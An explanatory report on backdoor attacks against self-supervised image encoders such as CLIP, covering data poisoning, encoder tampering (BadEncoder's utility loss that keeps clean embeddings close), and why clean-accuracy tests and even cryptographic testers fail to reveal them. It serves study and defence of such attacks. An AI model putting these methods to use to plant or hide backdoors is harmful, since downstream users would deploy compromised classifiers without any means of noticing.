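# Backdoors in self-supervised encoders and why clean accuracy does not reveal them

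## What is a self-supervised encoder, and how does a backdoor get into one?

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers that represents it, called an embedding. Photographs with similar content should get similar embeddings. Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on data without labels such as "dog" or "stop sign". Developers instead make a training task from the data itself, such as matching two altered copies of one image. Because labelling is slow and expensive, this lets them train on far more images than they could label. Other people can then use the finished encoder for tasks its developers did not anticipate.

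A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model. The model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker chose, and then it gives the output the attacker wanted. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for US street signs that read stop signs as speed limits when a special sticker was on them. In that experiment, the attacker trained the classifier. An attacker who backdoors an encoder doesn't need access to the classifier, because whoever builds one on that encoder brings the backdoor in with it.

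### From unlabelled images to a working classifier

Modern encoders are large and are trained on very large datasets. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of image encoders from Meta. The developers started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, automatically selected 1.689 billion of them, and added images chosen for their relevance to common tasks. The largest network has 6.7 billion parameters and represents an image as 4,096 numbers. Its developers intend people to use it "frozen", with its weights unchanged, for many tasks. Downloading such networks is routine. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026), for example, compared one new encoder for images, video and text with 13 others whose weights are openly available.

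The training is easiest to follow in SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced. Take a batch of *N* images and alter each one twice at random, by cropping it, shifting its colours and blurring it. These alterations are augmentations, and they yield 2*N* views. The encoder turns each view into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the embedding into a second list of numbers, *z*, on which the method computes its loss. (After training, the developers throw the projection head away and keep the encoder.) For two views *i* and *j* of the same image, the contrastive loss is

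$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch, including view *i*'s true partner. The constant τ, the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. When view *i* is much more similar to its partner than to the rest of the batch, the fraction is close to one and the loss is close to zero. Training therefore moves the lists for two copies of the same image closer together and those for different images further apart. In the largest batches Chen and colleagues used, the encoder had to distinguish each pair from 16,382 other views.

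Any feature that survives both alterations can help to match the copies, whether or not a person would care about it, because this formula has no term for what the images depict. Colour is a harmless example. Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colour distributions, and Chen and colleagues suspected that a network trained with cropping alone could match the crops by colour and learn little else. Adding random colour changes made the matching harder and the embeddings much better. Later methods use other losses (DINOv3 combines an objective for whole images with one for small patches), but many still compare several views of each image.

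Suppose a company wants software to recognise traffic signs. It downloads an encoder, keeps its weights fixed, runs labelled photographs of signs through the encoder and trains a linear classifier on the embeddings. For an embedding *h*, the classifier computes a score for each class, *w*·*h* + *b*, and picks the class with the highest score. The company trains only the *w* and *b* for each class. This arrangement is called a linear probe. Researchers also use it to evaluate encoders, because they expect a good embedding to let even a simple classifier do well.

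If the encoder comes with a matching text encoder, the company can skip training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained such a pair, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The loss is similar to SimCLR's, but it uses an image and its text instead of two views of one image. To classify signs, the company writes a sentence for each class ("A photo of a stop sign"), embeds the sentences and the photograph, and picks the sentence whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. This is called a zero-shot classifier. As Radford and colleagues point out, it is also a linear classifier, but the text encoder supplies the weights. In 2021, they listed recognizing German traffic signs among CLIP's weaknesses.

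Both classifiers receive only the embedding. Suppose the trigger is a small sticker and the attacker wants images containing it to be classified as "speed limit", the target class. A backdoored encoder maps a photograph of a stop sign with the sticker to an embedding like those of speed-limit signs. The company's classifier then correctly classifies that embedding as "speed limit".

### Data poisoning and encoder tampering

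In data poisoning, the attacker alters or adds training images and leaves the training to someone else. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who releases altered images on the web and hopes that a data-collection script will pick some of them up. This attacker doesn't need to know the network's design or settings. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, also assumes that the attacker knows only that the trainer uses self-supervised learning.

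The attack works without corrupting any labels. Saha and colleagues put the trigger only on images of the target class. They hypothesize that the trigger is an easy feature for matching views because it looks almost the same in all of them, and that the encoder comes to represent the trigger and the target class alike because the trigger appears only with that class. Their experiments are consistent with this hypothesis but don't prove it. When the trigger was present in only one of the two views, the average number of test images wrongly assigned to the target class fell from 461 to 52, compared with 23 for a clean encoder. The attack barely affected two older training methods that do not match views.

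The weak point of this route is that the attacker has to get the images into somebody's dataset. Most research assumed that an attacker could. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on ten large datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and concluded that an outsider with a modest budget could have changed a small share of each. At the time, they knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset.

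In encoder tampering, the attacker changes the weights of a finished encoder and then passes it on, so the attack doesn't depend on what data the provider happens to collect. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers two such attackers, the provider that trained the encoder and a third party that takes a clean encoder from an honest provider, plants the backdoor and republishes it. Both have the weights, a stock of unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target class, which they can find on the internet. Neither sees the company's labelled photographs or interferes with the training of its classifier. The attacker changes the encoder to give triggered images embeddings like that of the target picture, while keeping the embeddings of clean images roughly the same.

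Papers make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows about the encoder's eventual use. In *BadEncoder*, the attacker chooses the downstream task (the labelled task the encoder will later be used for) in advance, such as recognising traffic signs. In *DSBA* (2026), the attacker fully controls pretraining but does not know the downstream tasks. Both papers acknowledge that their attack reaches only people who take an encoder from an untrusted source. With data poisoning, even an honest provider can release a backdoored encoder.

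What this report calls encoder tampering has other names elsewhere. The *FIDA* paper (2026), which presents an attack on face encoders, calls it "model injection". *DEFUSE* includes it in "training manipulation", a wider term that also covers an attacker who runs the whole pretraining. Some attacks fall between the two routes. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews attacks on federated training, in which several organisations train one shared encoder without showing each other their data. A malicious participant controls its own data and the updates it sends, but not the finished weights.

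### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and the baseline

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the downstream classifier labels correctly. Comparing clean accuracy with a backdoored encoder to clean accuracy with a clean one shows whether the attack lowered it. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class.

An attack success rate means little without a baseline: the rate at which a classifier built on a clean encoder assigns the same triggered inputs to the target class. Jia and colleagues report baselines for several datasets, using encoders trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images. On German traffic signs the baseline was 2.79%, and on STL10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, it was 10.38%. On photographs of house numbers it was 37.53%, because the target class, the digit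 one, happened to be the commonest in the dataset. An attack success rate of 40% would be alarming for the traffic signs and close to nothing for the house numbers. (The rates Jia and colleagues measured after tampering were all above 95%.)

Accuracy on triggered images also needs a baseline, because the trigger patch covers part of the picture and causes some mistakes even in a model with no backdoor. In experiments by Saha and colleagues, pasting the trigger onto test images lowered the average accuracy of one clean model from 49.9% to 47.0%.

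Papers abbreviate their metrics differently. Jia and colleagues use "CA" only for a clean encoder. Their "BA", backdoored accuracy, is clean accuracy measured on a backdoored encoder, though it is easily mistaken for accuracy on triggered images. Saha and colleagues write "Acc" throughout and count false positives ("FP") where others give an attack success rate.

| What is measured | Jia and colleagues | Saha and colleagues |
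|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs labelled correctly, clean encoder | CA | Acc (clean model, clean data) |
| Clean inputs labelled correctly, backdoored encoder | BA | Acc (backdoored model, clean data) |
| Triggered inputs assigned to the target class, clean encoder | ASR-B | FP (clean model, patched data) |
| Triggered inputs assigned to the target class, backdoored encoder | ASR | FP (backdoored model, patched data) |

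The last two rows can be converted only roughly, because a false positive is always an image from another class, while Jia and colleagues describe putting the trigger on the test images without excluding those that already show the target class. For one training method with "goose" as the target class, Saha and colleagues counted 10 false positives for the clean encoder and 2,635 for the backdoored one. The second count is a little over half of the 4,950 test images that don't show a goose.

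Attack success rate also requires the downstream task to include the target class. A fruit classifier, for example, has no "speed limit" class. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), which abbreviates accuracy and attack success rate as "ACC" and "ASR", adds the missing class and images of it to the downstream dataset. This makes the attack measurable, but on a somewhat different task from the original.

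### Who could notice

Only the people who collect the data handle the images before training, and they cannot look at them all. Saha and colleagues observe that inspecting a dataset by hand costs about as much as labelling it, which is the expense self-supervised learning is meant to avoid. The Instagram images for DINOv3 were filtered automatically, first by the platform's content moderation and then by the team, which selected for variety and usefulness, but neither step checked for triggers.

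Many datasets are lists of web addresses, so the image a trainer downloads may no longer be the one the collector saw. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for every file, and six of the ten datasets they studied adopted such checks. A hash detects any later change to the file, including harmless ones such as resizing, but it cannot detect poisoning that happened before the collector recorded the image.

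An honest trainer can inspect the data, the whole training run, and the weights, which is more than anyone else can. But the trainer has no clean version of the encoder to compare it with, and making one would require data already known to be clean. If the provider is the attacker, nobody at this stage wants to find the backdoor.

The distributor, perhaps a website that hosts models for download, has the weights and whatever description came with them. The republishing attacker in *BadEncoder* would operate at this stage. Comparing the file with the original provider's release would reveal that somebody had changed it, but would not detect a backdoor that was already in the original.

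Downstream users typically have no access to the pretraining data or the training procedure (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *The Platonic Defense*). Some also lack the weights, because they use the encoder through an online service that takes in an image and returns an embedding. The traffic-sign company does have its own labelled photographs, and it can download other public encoders for comparison. It will most likely check the encoder by setting some of these photographs aside, classifying them and counting the mistakes. This measures only clean accuracy, unless one of the photographs happens to show a sign with the attacker's sticker on it.

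## Why does clean accuracy stay normal when the encoder is backdoored?

Suppose the traffic-sign company tests its classifier on 1,000 photographs. If none of them shows the attacker's sticker, the encoder's response to the sticker can't affect clean accuracy. If one does, the extra mistake lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

Planting a backdoor changes the encoder's weights, and every embedding depends on those weights, so the backdoor could also lower accuracy on photographs without the sticker, and the company's test could show the drop. Whether accuracy drops depends on how far the embeddings of those clean photographs move.

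### If clean embeddings do not move at all

If the backdoored encoder *f′* gives the same embedding as the clean encoder *f* for every image *x* without the trigger, so that *f′*(*x*) = *f*(*x*), then the company's labelled photographs have the same embeddings under both encoders. The company trains its classifier only on those embeddings and their labels, so with the same random choices during training it gets the same classifier. On test images without the trigger, that classifier receives the same embeddings and gives the same answers, so clean accuracy is identical for the two encoders.

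The same argument applies to nonlinear classifiers and to every task whose training and test images lack the trigger, not just traffic signs. This includes tasks the attacker never thought of. A user could run a hundred clean benchmarks and get matching scores on all of them. The argument requires the encoder to be frozen, however. If the company also adjusts the encoder's own weights (fine-tuning), *f* and *f′* start from different weights and may end up giving different embeddings.

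Theoretical work on classifiers trained with labels suggests that a backdoored model can match a clean one exactly on clean images and still respond very differently to triggered ones. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) start from the fact that real data often leave some of a model's input directions unused. For example, if a pixel is black in every photograph, a model can respond to changes in that pixel in any way without affecting its answers on ordinary photographs. This spare capacity lets the model learn "two classifiers in one", the correct one for ordinary inputs and one of the attacker's choosing for marked inputs. Manoj and Blum remark that this makes a backdoor hard to detect from training or validation accuracy alone.

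In one special case the agreement is exact. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, consider a linear classifier and a poisoned training example that lies along a direction *u* that clean data never use, so that *u*·*x* = 0 for every clean input *x*. Split the classifier's weights into a part *v* perpendicular to *u* and a part *au* along it. For any clean input,

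$$w \cdot x = v \cdot x + a\,(u \cdot x) = v \cdot x$$

The classifier's weights are *w* = *v* + *au*, where *u* has length one and *v* is perpendicular to it. Clean inputs have no component along *u*, so *a* doesn't affect their scores. Training also sets *v* and *a* independently, because the loss on the clean examples depends only on *v*, the loss on the poisoned example depends only on *a*, and the usual penalty on large weights splits into separate terms, ‖*w*‖² = ‖*v*‖² + *a*². Training therefore finds the same *v* as it would without the poison, and the poisoned and clean classifiers agree on every clean input. The backdoor works because inputs with a component along *u* get a different score.

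Deep encoders are not linear, and few directions in real data are completely unused, so a backdoor probably moves clean embeddings a little.

### If they move a little

Write *s<sub>i</sub>* = *w<sub>i</sub>*·*h* + *b<sub>i</sub>* for a linear classifier's score for class *i*. Keep the classifier fixed and let the embedding of one photograph move from *h* to *h′*, a distance *d*. The constants *b* cancel, so the gap between the scores of classes *i* and *j* changes by

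$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot (h' - h)$$

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the gap changes by at most ‖*w<sub>i</sub>* − *w<sub>j</sub>*‖*d*. If the classifier chose class *i* before, it still chooses class *i* as long as

$$d < \min_{j \neq i} \frac{s_i(h) - s_j(h)}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the embedding to the nearest point where the classifier's prediction would change. For example, if the gap is 3 and ‖*w<sub>i</sub>* − *w<sub>j</sub>*‖ = 2, the embedding can move any distance less than 1.5 without changing the prediction.

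Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved this condition in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* to determine when a small malicious change to an image can change a classifier's prediction. The same algebra applies when the embedding moves because the encoder was altered. In their experiments, every image that met the condition kept its class under attack, and so did some images that failed it. An embedding can therefore often move further than the bound allows without changing the predicted class.

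Therefore, only photographs whose embeddings moved further than their distance to a boundary can change clean accuracy. Some of them go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the net change is usually smaller than their share of the test set. To make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the attacker's sticker has to move the embedding at least as far as the boundary. An encoder can make these large movements for photographs with the sticker while moving the embeddings of clean photographs only slightly.

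The bound describes a zero-shot classifier well, since its weights come from a text encoder that the attacker did not modify. With a linear probe, the company trains new weights on the backdoored encoder's embeddings. This tends to help the attacker, because a retrained classifier can keep its clean accuracy after some large movements of the embeddings as well as small ones. For example, if *f′* applies the same rotation to all clean embeddings, each may move a long way, but a classifier whose weights are rotated in the same way gives every clean photograph the same scores as before.

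### BadEncoder makes small movements an objective

The attack of Jia and colleagues on finished encoders builds this argument into its training objective, which is a weighted sum of three terms. Two terms plant the backdoor: one moves the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the target picture, and the other keeps the picture's own embedding where it was. The third, the utility loss, compares the two encoders on the attacker's stock of unlabelled images, *D*:

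$$L_{\text{utility}} = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x), f(x)\big)$$

Here sim is again cosine similarity. For embeddings of length one, a similarity of *c* corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2*c*), so a similarity of 0.99 means the embedding moved by about 0.14. Lowering the utility loss therefore lowers the *d* in the margin bound, on average over the stock. The loss does not depend on labels or a particular task, so one optimisation can protect accuracy on many tasks. Jia and colleagues justify the loss by the zero-shot case, in which the classifier cannot adapt to embeddings that have moved. The more recent *DSBA* similarly requires its attacker to preserve "functional equivalence" between the backdoored and the original encoder.

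In the main experiment, Jia and colleagues trained an encoder on CIFAR10, planted a backdoor in it, and built STL10 classifiers on both versions. Clean accuracy was 76.14% with the clean encoder and 76.18% with the backdoored one, a difference of three images out of the 8,000 in STL10's test set. Attack success was 10.38% with the clean encoder and 99.73% with the backdoored one.

The same pattern held across tasks. The experiments used encoders pretrained on two datasets, with backdoors aimed at three tasks for each, and measured clean accuracy on all three tasks regardless of which one was targeted. Leaving house numbers aside for now, this gives twelve comparisons. Clean accuracy rose in six and fell in six, and the largest change was 0.71 percentage points. The attacker's images also did not have to resemble the images the user cared about. When the attacker used photographs of food,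 clean accuracy on STL10 was 75.99% and attack success was 98.15%.

Removing one term at a time shows what each contributes. These figures are for the CIFAR10 encoder and STL10, where the clean encoder scored 76.14%:

| Term removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Triggered images resemble the target picture | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Target picture keeps its embedding | 75.85% | 59.15% |
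| Utility loss | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Accuracy falls without the utility loss because an encoder could satisfy the other two terms perfectly by giving every image the embedding of the target picture. No classifier could then tell any two images apart. The encoder trained without the utility loss evidently moved only partway toward this extreme, since its classifier still got half of the images right.

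Attack success also collapses without the utility loss, even though nothing in that loss concerns the trigger, because the attack works through the user's classifier. The trigger gives an image an embedding like that of the target picture, here a truck, and the classifier then assigns the image to the same class as the picture. Jia and colleagues report that without the utility loss the classifier no longer recognised the picture as a truck, so the trigger sent images to some other class. They saw the same failure with an intact encoder when they used two other pictures of trucks that the classifier misclassified. Attack success rates were 11.64% and 0.23%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 76%.

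In this attack, a strong backdoor and high clean accuracy go together up to a point, although one might have expected a trade-off between them. The attacker needs the user to end up with a good classifier, because a bad one may not recognise the target class.

### The house numbers

Clean accuracy did rise substantially on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. With encoders trained on CIFAR10, it rose from 58.50% for the clean encoder to between 68.68% and 69.32% for the backdoored ones. With encoders trained on STL10, it rose by between 8.5 and 10.2 points. Accuracy rose even when the attacker had targeted a different task.

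Jia and colleagues suspect that the additional training improved the encoder's features for SVHN, whose images often contain distracting digits beside the one to be classified. Accuracy on SVHN rose with the size of the attacker's stock of images, which supports this explanation, but it remains a guess. The gain nearly disappeared for larger encoders. Accuracy on SVHN rose from 72.55% to 73.77% with an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet, and fell from 70.60% to 70.27% with CLIP and a trained classifier.

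Whatever the cause, a ten-point change in accuracy means that the embeddings of house numbers moved substantially. The utility loss kept *f′* close to *f* on images like those in the stock, but house numbers look quite different from the animals and vehicles of CIFAR10. So *f′* was not close to *f* on every clean input, and the attacker was lucky that the change improved accuracy.

With 26,032 test images, chance cannot explain a gap this large, so someone who tested both encoders on house numbers would know they differed. But a user who has only the backdoored encoder has nothing to compare its 69% score to, and even a user who has both might attribute the improvement to ordinary further training. People who check a model for damage usually look for a drop in accuracy.

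### Poisoned data, with nothing to protect accuracy

Clean accuracy stays normal even when the attacker poisons the data and can't add a utility loss. In that case, someone else runs the training, usually without a clean encoder *f* to compare with.

Saha and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with triggers on 0.5% of the training images. They repeated the attack with ten combinations of trigger and target class. The backdoored encoders trained with MoCo v2, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, had an average clean accuracy of 50.1%, compared with 49.9% for an encoder trained on clean data.

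On triggered images, the backdoored encoder produced an average of 461 false positives for the target class, compared with about 23 for a clean encoder. Since 4,950 of the 5,000 test images show other classes, the false positive rate was 9.3%, up from 0.5% with the clean encoder, roughly a factor of twenty. This is far below the 99% that Jia and colleagues reached by tampering with a finished encoder, but it is still a considerable effect for an attacker who altered about 650 images and had no part in the training.

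We can compare the change in clean accuracy, 0.2 points or about ten images, with the standard error to judge whether it is real. An accuracy *A* measured on *N* independent test images has a standard error of √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*N*). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 points for a language model with 50% accuracy on 164 programming problems. For 50% accuracy on 5,000 images, it is 0.7 points, and the difference between two such measurements on separate sets of images would have a standard error of 1 point.

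Testing both encoders on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only images on which the two classifiers disagree can contribute to the difference in accuracy. If they disagreed on, say, a tenth of the images, the standard error would be about 0.45 percentage points, so a change of 0.2 points would still be well within the noise.

Accuracy also varies between runs because training is random. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier on CIFAR10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on 10,000 test images. Almost all of this difference depended on which images happened to be in the test set, since runs that did well on one half of it did no better than average on the other half. Jordan's networks learned from labels, so the figure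 is only a rough guide for self-supervised encoders. The ten backdoored MoCo v2 encoders had accuracies from 49.6% to 50.8%, a similar range that includes the clean encoder's 49.9%.

Poisoning probably had no consistent effect on clean accuracy, although backdoored encoders scored higher with two other training methods in the same experiments. For BYOL, all ten backdoored encoders had higher clean accuracy than the clean one, by 1.7 points on average, and for MSF all ten were higher by an average of 1.1 points. But each set of ten was compared with a single clean encoder, and one unlucky training run for that encoder would make all ten look good. When Saha and colleagues trained the classifiers on ten times as many labelled images, BYOL's advantage became a deficit of 0.2 points.

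Statistical theory for labelled data gives a reason to expect this. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, bound the expected error of a poisoned classifier on clean inputs. If ρ is the poisoning rate and *r* is the model's error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data it learned from, then

$$r_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{r}{1 - \rho} + \text{(a term for the overlap between clean and triggered inputs)}$$

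A model can't do well on a mixture that is 99.5% clean without doing well on the clean part. At a poisoning rate of ρ = 0.005, its error on clean inputs is at most 1/(1 − ρ), or about 1.005, times its error on the mixture, so the poison barely affects clean accuracy as long as triggered inputs look different enough from clean ones. The matching bound for triggered inputs has a factor of 1/ρ, or 200, which guarantees very little about the backdoor, so a low poisoning rate puts the backdoor at far more risk than clean accuracy.

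The theorem assumes two classes, correct labels for the clean data, and a trigger that shifts every input by the same amount, so it doesn't apply directly to MoCo v2. But the contrastive loss is also an average over training images, nearly all of which are clean, so the encoder gets almost the same training on ordinary photographs as it would have without the attack.

The results at different poisoning rates fit this explanation. When Saha and colleagues doubled the rate from 0.5% to 1%, false positives rose from 461 to 1,683, which is 34% of the images that could be false positives. Average clean accuracy was 50.1% at both rates.

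Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, reran six data-poisoning attacks on CIFAR10 under common conditions, each with four training methods. Clean accuracy was between 75% and 85% for all the encoders, and they found that none of the attacks reduced it significantly. Attack success ranged from about 10%, chance level for ten classes, to nearly 100%, so clean accuracy did not indicate which encoders contained a working backdoor. The CTRL attack reached 97.9% on encoders trained with SimCLR and failed completely on those trained with MoCo v2.

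Dai and colleagues reran Saha and colleagues' attack and had less success with it. Its success rate was between 13% and 39% on CIFAR10 and near chance on ImageNet-100, so how often the attack works is somewhat uncertain. As in the original experiments, the attack left clean accuracy intact.

### Accuracy on triggered images is a weak signal too

Ordinary accuracy can understate a backdoor's effect even when it is measured on images with the trigger. For MoCo v2, Saha and colleagues found that accuracy on these images averaged 42.5% with the backdoored encoders, against the clean encoder's baseline of 47.0%. That fall of 4.5 points seems small next to the twentyfold increase in false positives.

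The backdoor added about 438 false positives. The clean encoder's classifier got 47% of triggered images right, so roughly 206 of the 438 had been correct before. For the rest, the trigger replaced one wrong answer with another, which doesn't change accuracy. Losing 206 correct answers out of 5,000 lowers accuracy by 4.1 points, close to the drop Saha and colleagues measured. The less accurate the classifier is without the backdoor, the more this drop understates the backdoor's effect.

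Accuracy on triggered images can also fall without a successful attack. For an MSF encoder with Rottweiler as the target class, it dropped from 53.9% to 38.8%, but the number of images misclassified as Rottweilers barely changed, from 15 to 14. The trigger caused more errors without causing more predictions of the target class.

### When clean accuracy does fall

Some attacks do lower clean accuracy. When Jia and colleagues backdoored an encoder without a utility term in the training loss, clean accuracy on STL10 fell by 26 points, which any user with a rough idea of what to expect on that dataset would notice.

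Their attack on CLIP reduced a zero-shot classifier's clean accuracy on STL10 from 94.60% to 92.80%. That is a drop of 144 images out of 8,000, well outside sampling error. With a trained classifier, accuracy fell only from 97.09% to 96.69%. The margin bound offers a likely explanation, since a trained classifier can adapt when embeddings move but a zero-shot classifier can't. The attacker's choice of target picture may also have differed between the two experiments, so they don't isolate this cause. A user who still had the original CLIP could detect the zero-shot drop by comparison, but 92.80% would look like a good score to anyone else.

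The overlap term in Wang and colleagues' bound suggests that clean accuracy can also fall when triggered inputs look much like clean ones, because a model then can't respond to the trigger without making mistakes on ordinary inputs. They tested this with a classifier trained on labelled CIFAR10 images, using square triggers of different brightness. A fainter trigger gave 90% clean accuracy and 87% attack success, while a brighter one gave 93% and 99%. A high poisoning rate can also harm clean accuracy, because it increases the factor 1/(1 − ρ).

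Saha and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack, in which the attacker wants triggered images misclassified as any wrong class. They put triggers on 5% of the training images, chosen from all classes, ten times the share in their main experiment. Average clean accuracy fell from 50.34% to 49.42%. This is the clearest fall in any of their attacks on MoCo v2, but it amounts to only 46 images. Clean accuracy ranged from 48.78% to 50.54% across the five triggers they tried, so one backdoored encoder did better than the clean one. On triggered images, accuracy fell from 46.63% to 41.70%.

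Normal clean accuracy therefore rules out little beyond tampering that ruins the encoder for the task at hand and triggers that are common in the test images. If 5% of the STL10 test images had contained the trigger, the backdoor would have lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 3 points, which a comparison with the clean encoder would have revealed. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a trigger that ordinary photographs don't contain.

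A backdoored encoder can even have higher clean accuracy than a repaired one. Saha and colleagues tried to remove their backdoor by training a new encoder to imitate the backdoored one, using only clean images. With a quarter of the clean dataset, this reduced false positives from 1,683 to 38, but clean accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With a twentieth of the dataset, clean accuracy fell to 32.1%. The repair lowered clean accuracy far more than the attack had, so a user who chose between the two encoders by clean accuracy would pick the backdoored one.

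## Could a larger or more varied clean test find the backdoor?

Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in a fraction *q* of ordinary photographs. A random test set of *n* photographs then includes at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If *q* is one in a million and *n* is 50,000, the chance that at least one test photograph contains the trigger is about 4.9%. When this happens, usually only one photograph contains it, and the resulting mistake lowers accuracy by 0.002 percentage points. The standard error of an 80% accuracy measured on 50,000 images is 0.18 points, about ninety times as large.

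A test with three million photographs would have a 95% chance of including the trigger. The accuracy figure still wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the expected drop is at most *q*, or 0.0001 points, however large the test. For a drop that small to reach two standard errors, the traffic-sign company would need 4*A*(1 − *A*)/*q*² photographs, where *A* is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy that is 640 billion, nearly forty times the number of Instagram posts in DINOv3's initial data pool. The company would also have to know the clean encoder's accuracy exactly.

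A large test could at least supply a triggered photograph for someone to look at. But all three million photographs would need labels, and at 80% accuracy the company would have to go through 600,000 mistakes to find the three or so that the trigger caused.

One in a million is only an illustration. An attacker can make *q* far smaller by designing an artificial pattern as the trigger, but *q* is larger if the trigger is an everyday object.

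### Other measurements on clean photographs

Accuracy reduces each answer to right or wrong and averages the results, so other measurements on the same photographs might reveal more. They can help only if the test happens to contain triggered photographs or if planting the backdoor changed the embeddings of clean photographs.

Counting errors by class helps in the first case. Suppose 20 of 50,000 test photographs contain the attacker's sticker and the classifier assigns all 20 to the target class. Overall accuracy falls by at most 0.04 percentage points. But if the target class normally has 10 false positives, it now has 30, a noticeable increase. For this count, the company needs enough labelled photographs of every class and has to know that 10 is normal. Without a clean encoder for comparison, 30 false positives might only mean that the target sign looks like several others.

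A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the photographs for which it reports 80% confidence. Confidence depends on the gaps between class scores, which can change even when no embedding moves far enough to change a prediction, so measuring calibration could reveal movements that accuracy misses. However, the company trains its classifier on the suspect embeddings, and this training may correct the confidence as well. The company would again need a clean encoder's result for comparison, since a classifier can be badly calibrated without any backdoor.

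Accuracy on shifted data, such as signs photographed at night or in snow, is more likely to expose tampering, because an attacker has less control over the embeddings of unfamiliar images, as the house numbers showed. This test requires labelled photographs from unusual conditions and the clean encoder's score on them.

The most sensitive of these measures is the similarity between the suspect encoder's embeddings and those of a trusted copy. It needs no labels and shows directly how far each embedding moved. But a company that has a trusted copy can simply use it. If the question is whether somebody altered a republished encoder, comparing file hashes is easier still. An encoder from a separate training run is a poor substitute for a copy, because two honest runs can produce embeddings that differ by a rotation and in many smaller ways. (DECREE, a detector for encoders, avoids the problem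 by comparing embeddings from the suspect encoder with one another.)

### Backdoors that pass every efficient test

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found with any choice of photographs or measurements, however clever.

Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a classifier *h*. The attacker's returns a classifier *h̃* and a secret key, with which the attacker can slightly alter an input so that *h̃* gives a different answer. A tester *A* receives one of the two classifiers and outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester satisfies

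$$\big|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1]\big| \le k^{-\omega(1)}$$

The security parameter *k* plays the same role as key length in cryptography. An efficient tester has a running time that grows no faster than some power of *k*, and the right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any power of *k*. For large *k*, an efficient tester therefore does barely better than random guessing.

The definition has three versions, which differ in what the tester can see. With statistic access, the tester learns only averages over the data, such as the expected loss. The company's accuracy test gives this kind of access. With black-box access, the tester can submit any inputs and read the answers. With white-box access, the tester gets all the weights.

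The black-box result relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but forging a valid signature without the secret key is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a classifier that treats part of its input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original classifier. Any input on which the two classifiers differ must therefore contain a valid signature, so finding one without the secret key is as infeasible as forging a signature.

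A larger or more varied test does not help with such a classifier. Per-class errors, calibration and accuracy on shifted data depend only on the classifier's answers to inputs that the tester can find, and the two classifiers agree on all of those inputs. A simpler version of the construction, with a checksum in place of the signature, shows how small *q* can be. An input passes a *k*-bit checksum by chance with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, which is about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> for 100 bits.

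The result holds for any original classifier. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The result is less worrying for someone who can read the weights, because the network has to contain the signature check somewhere, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. It mainly concerns people who use a model through an online service.

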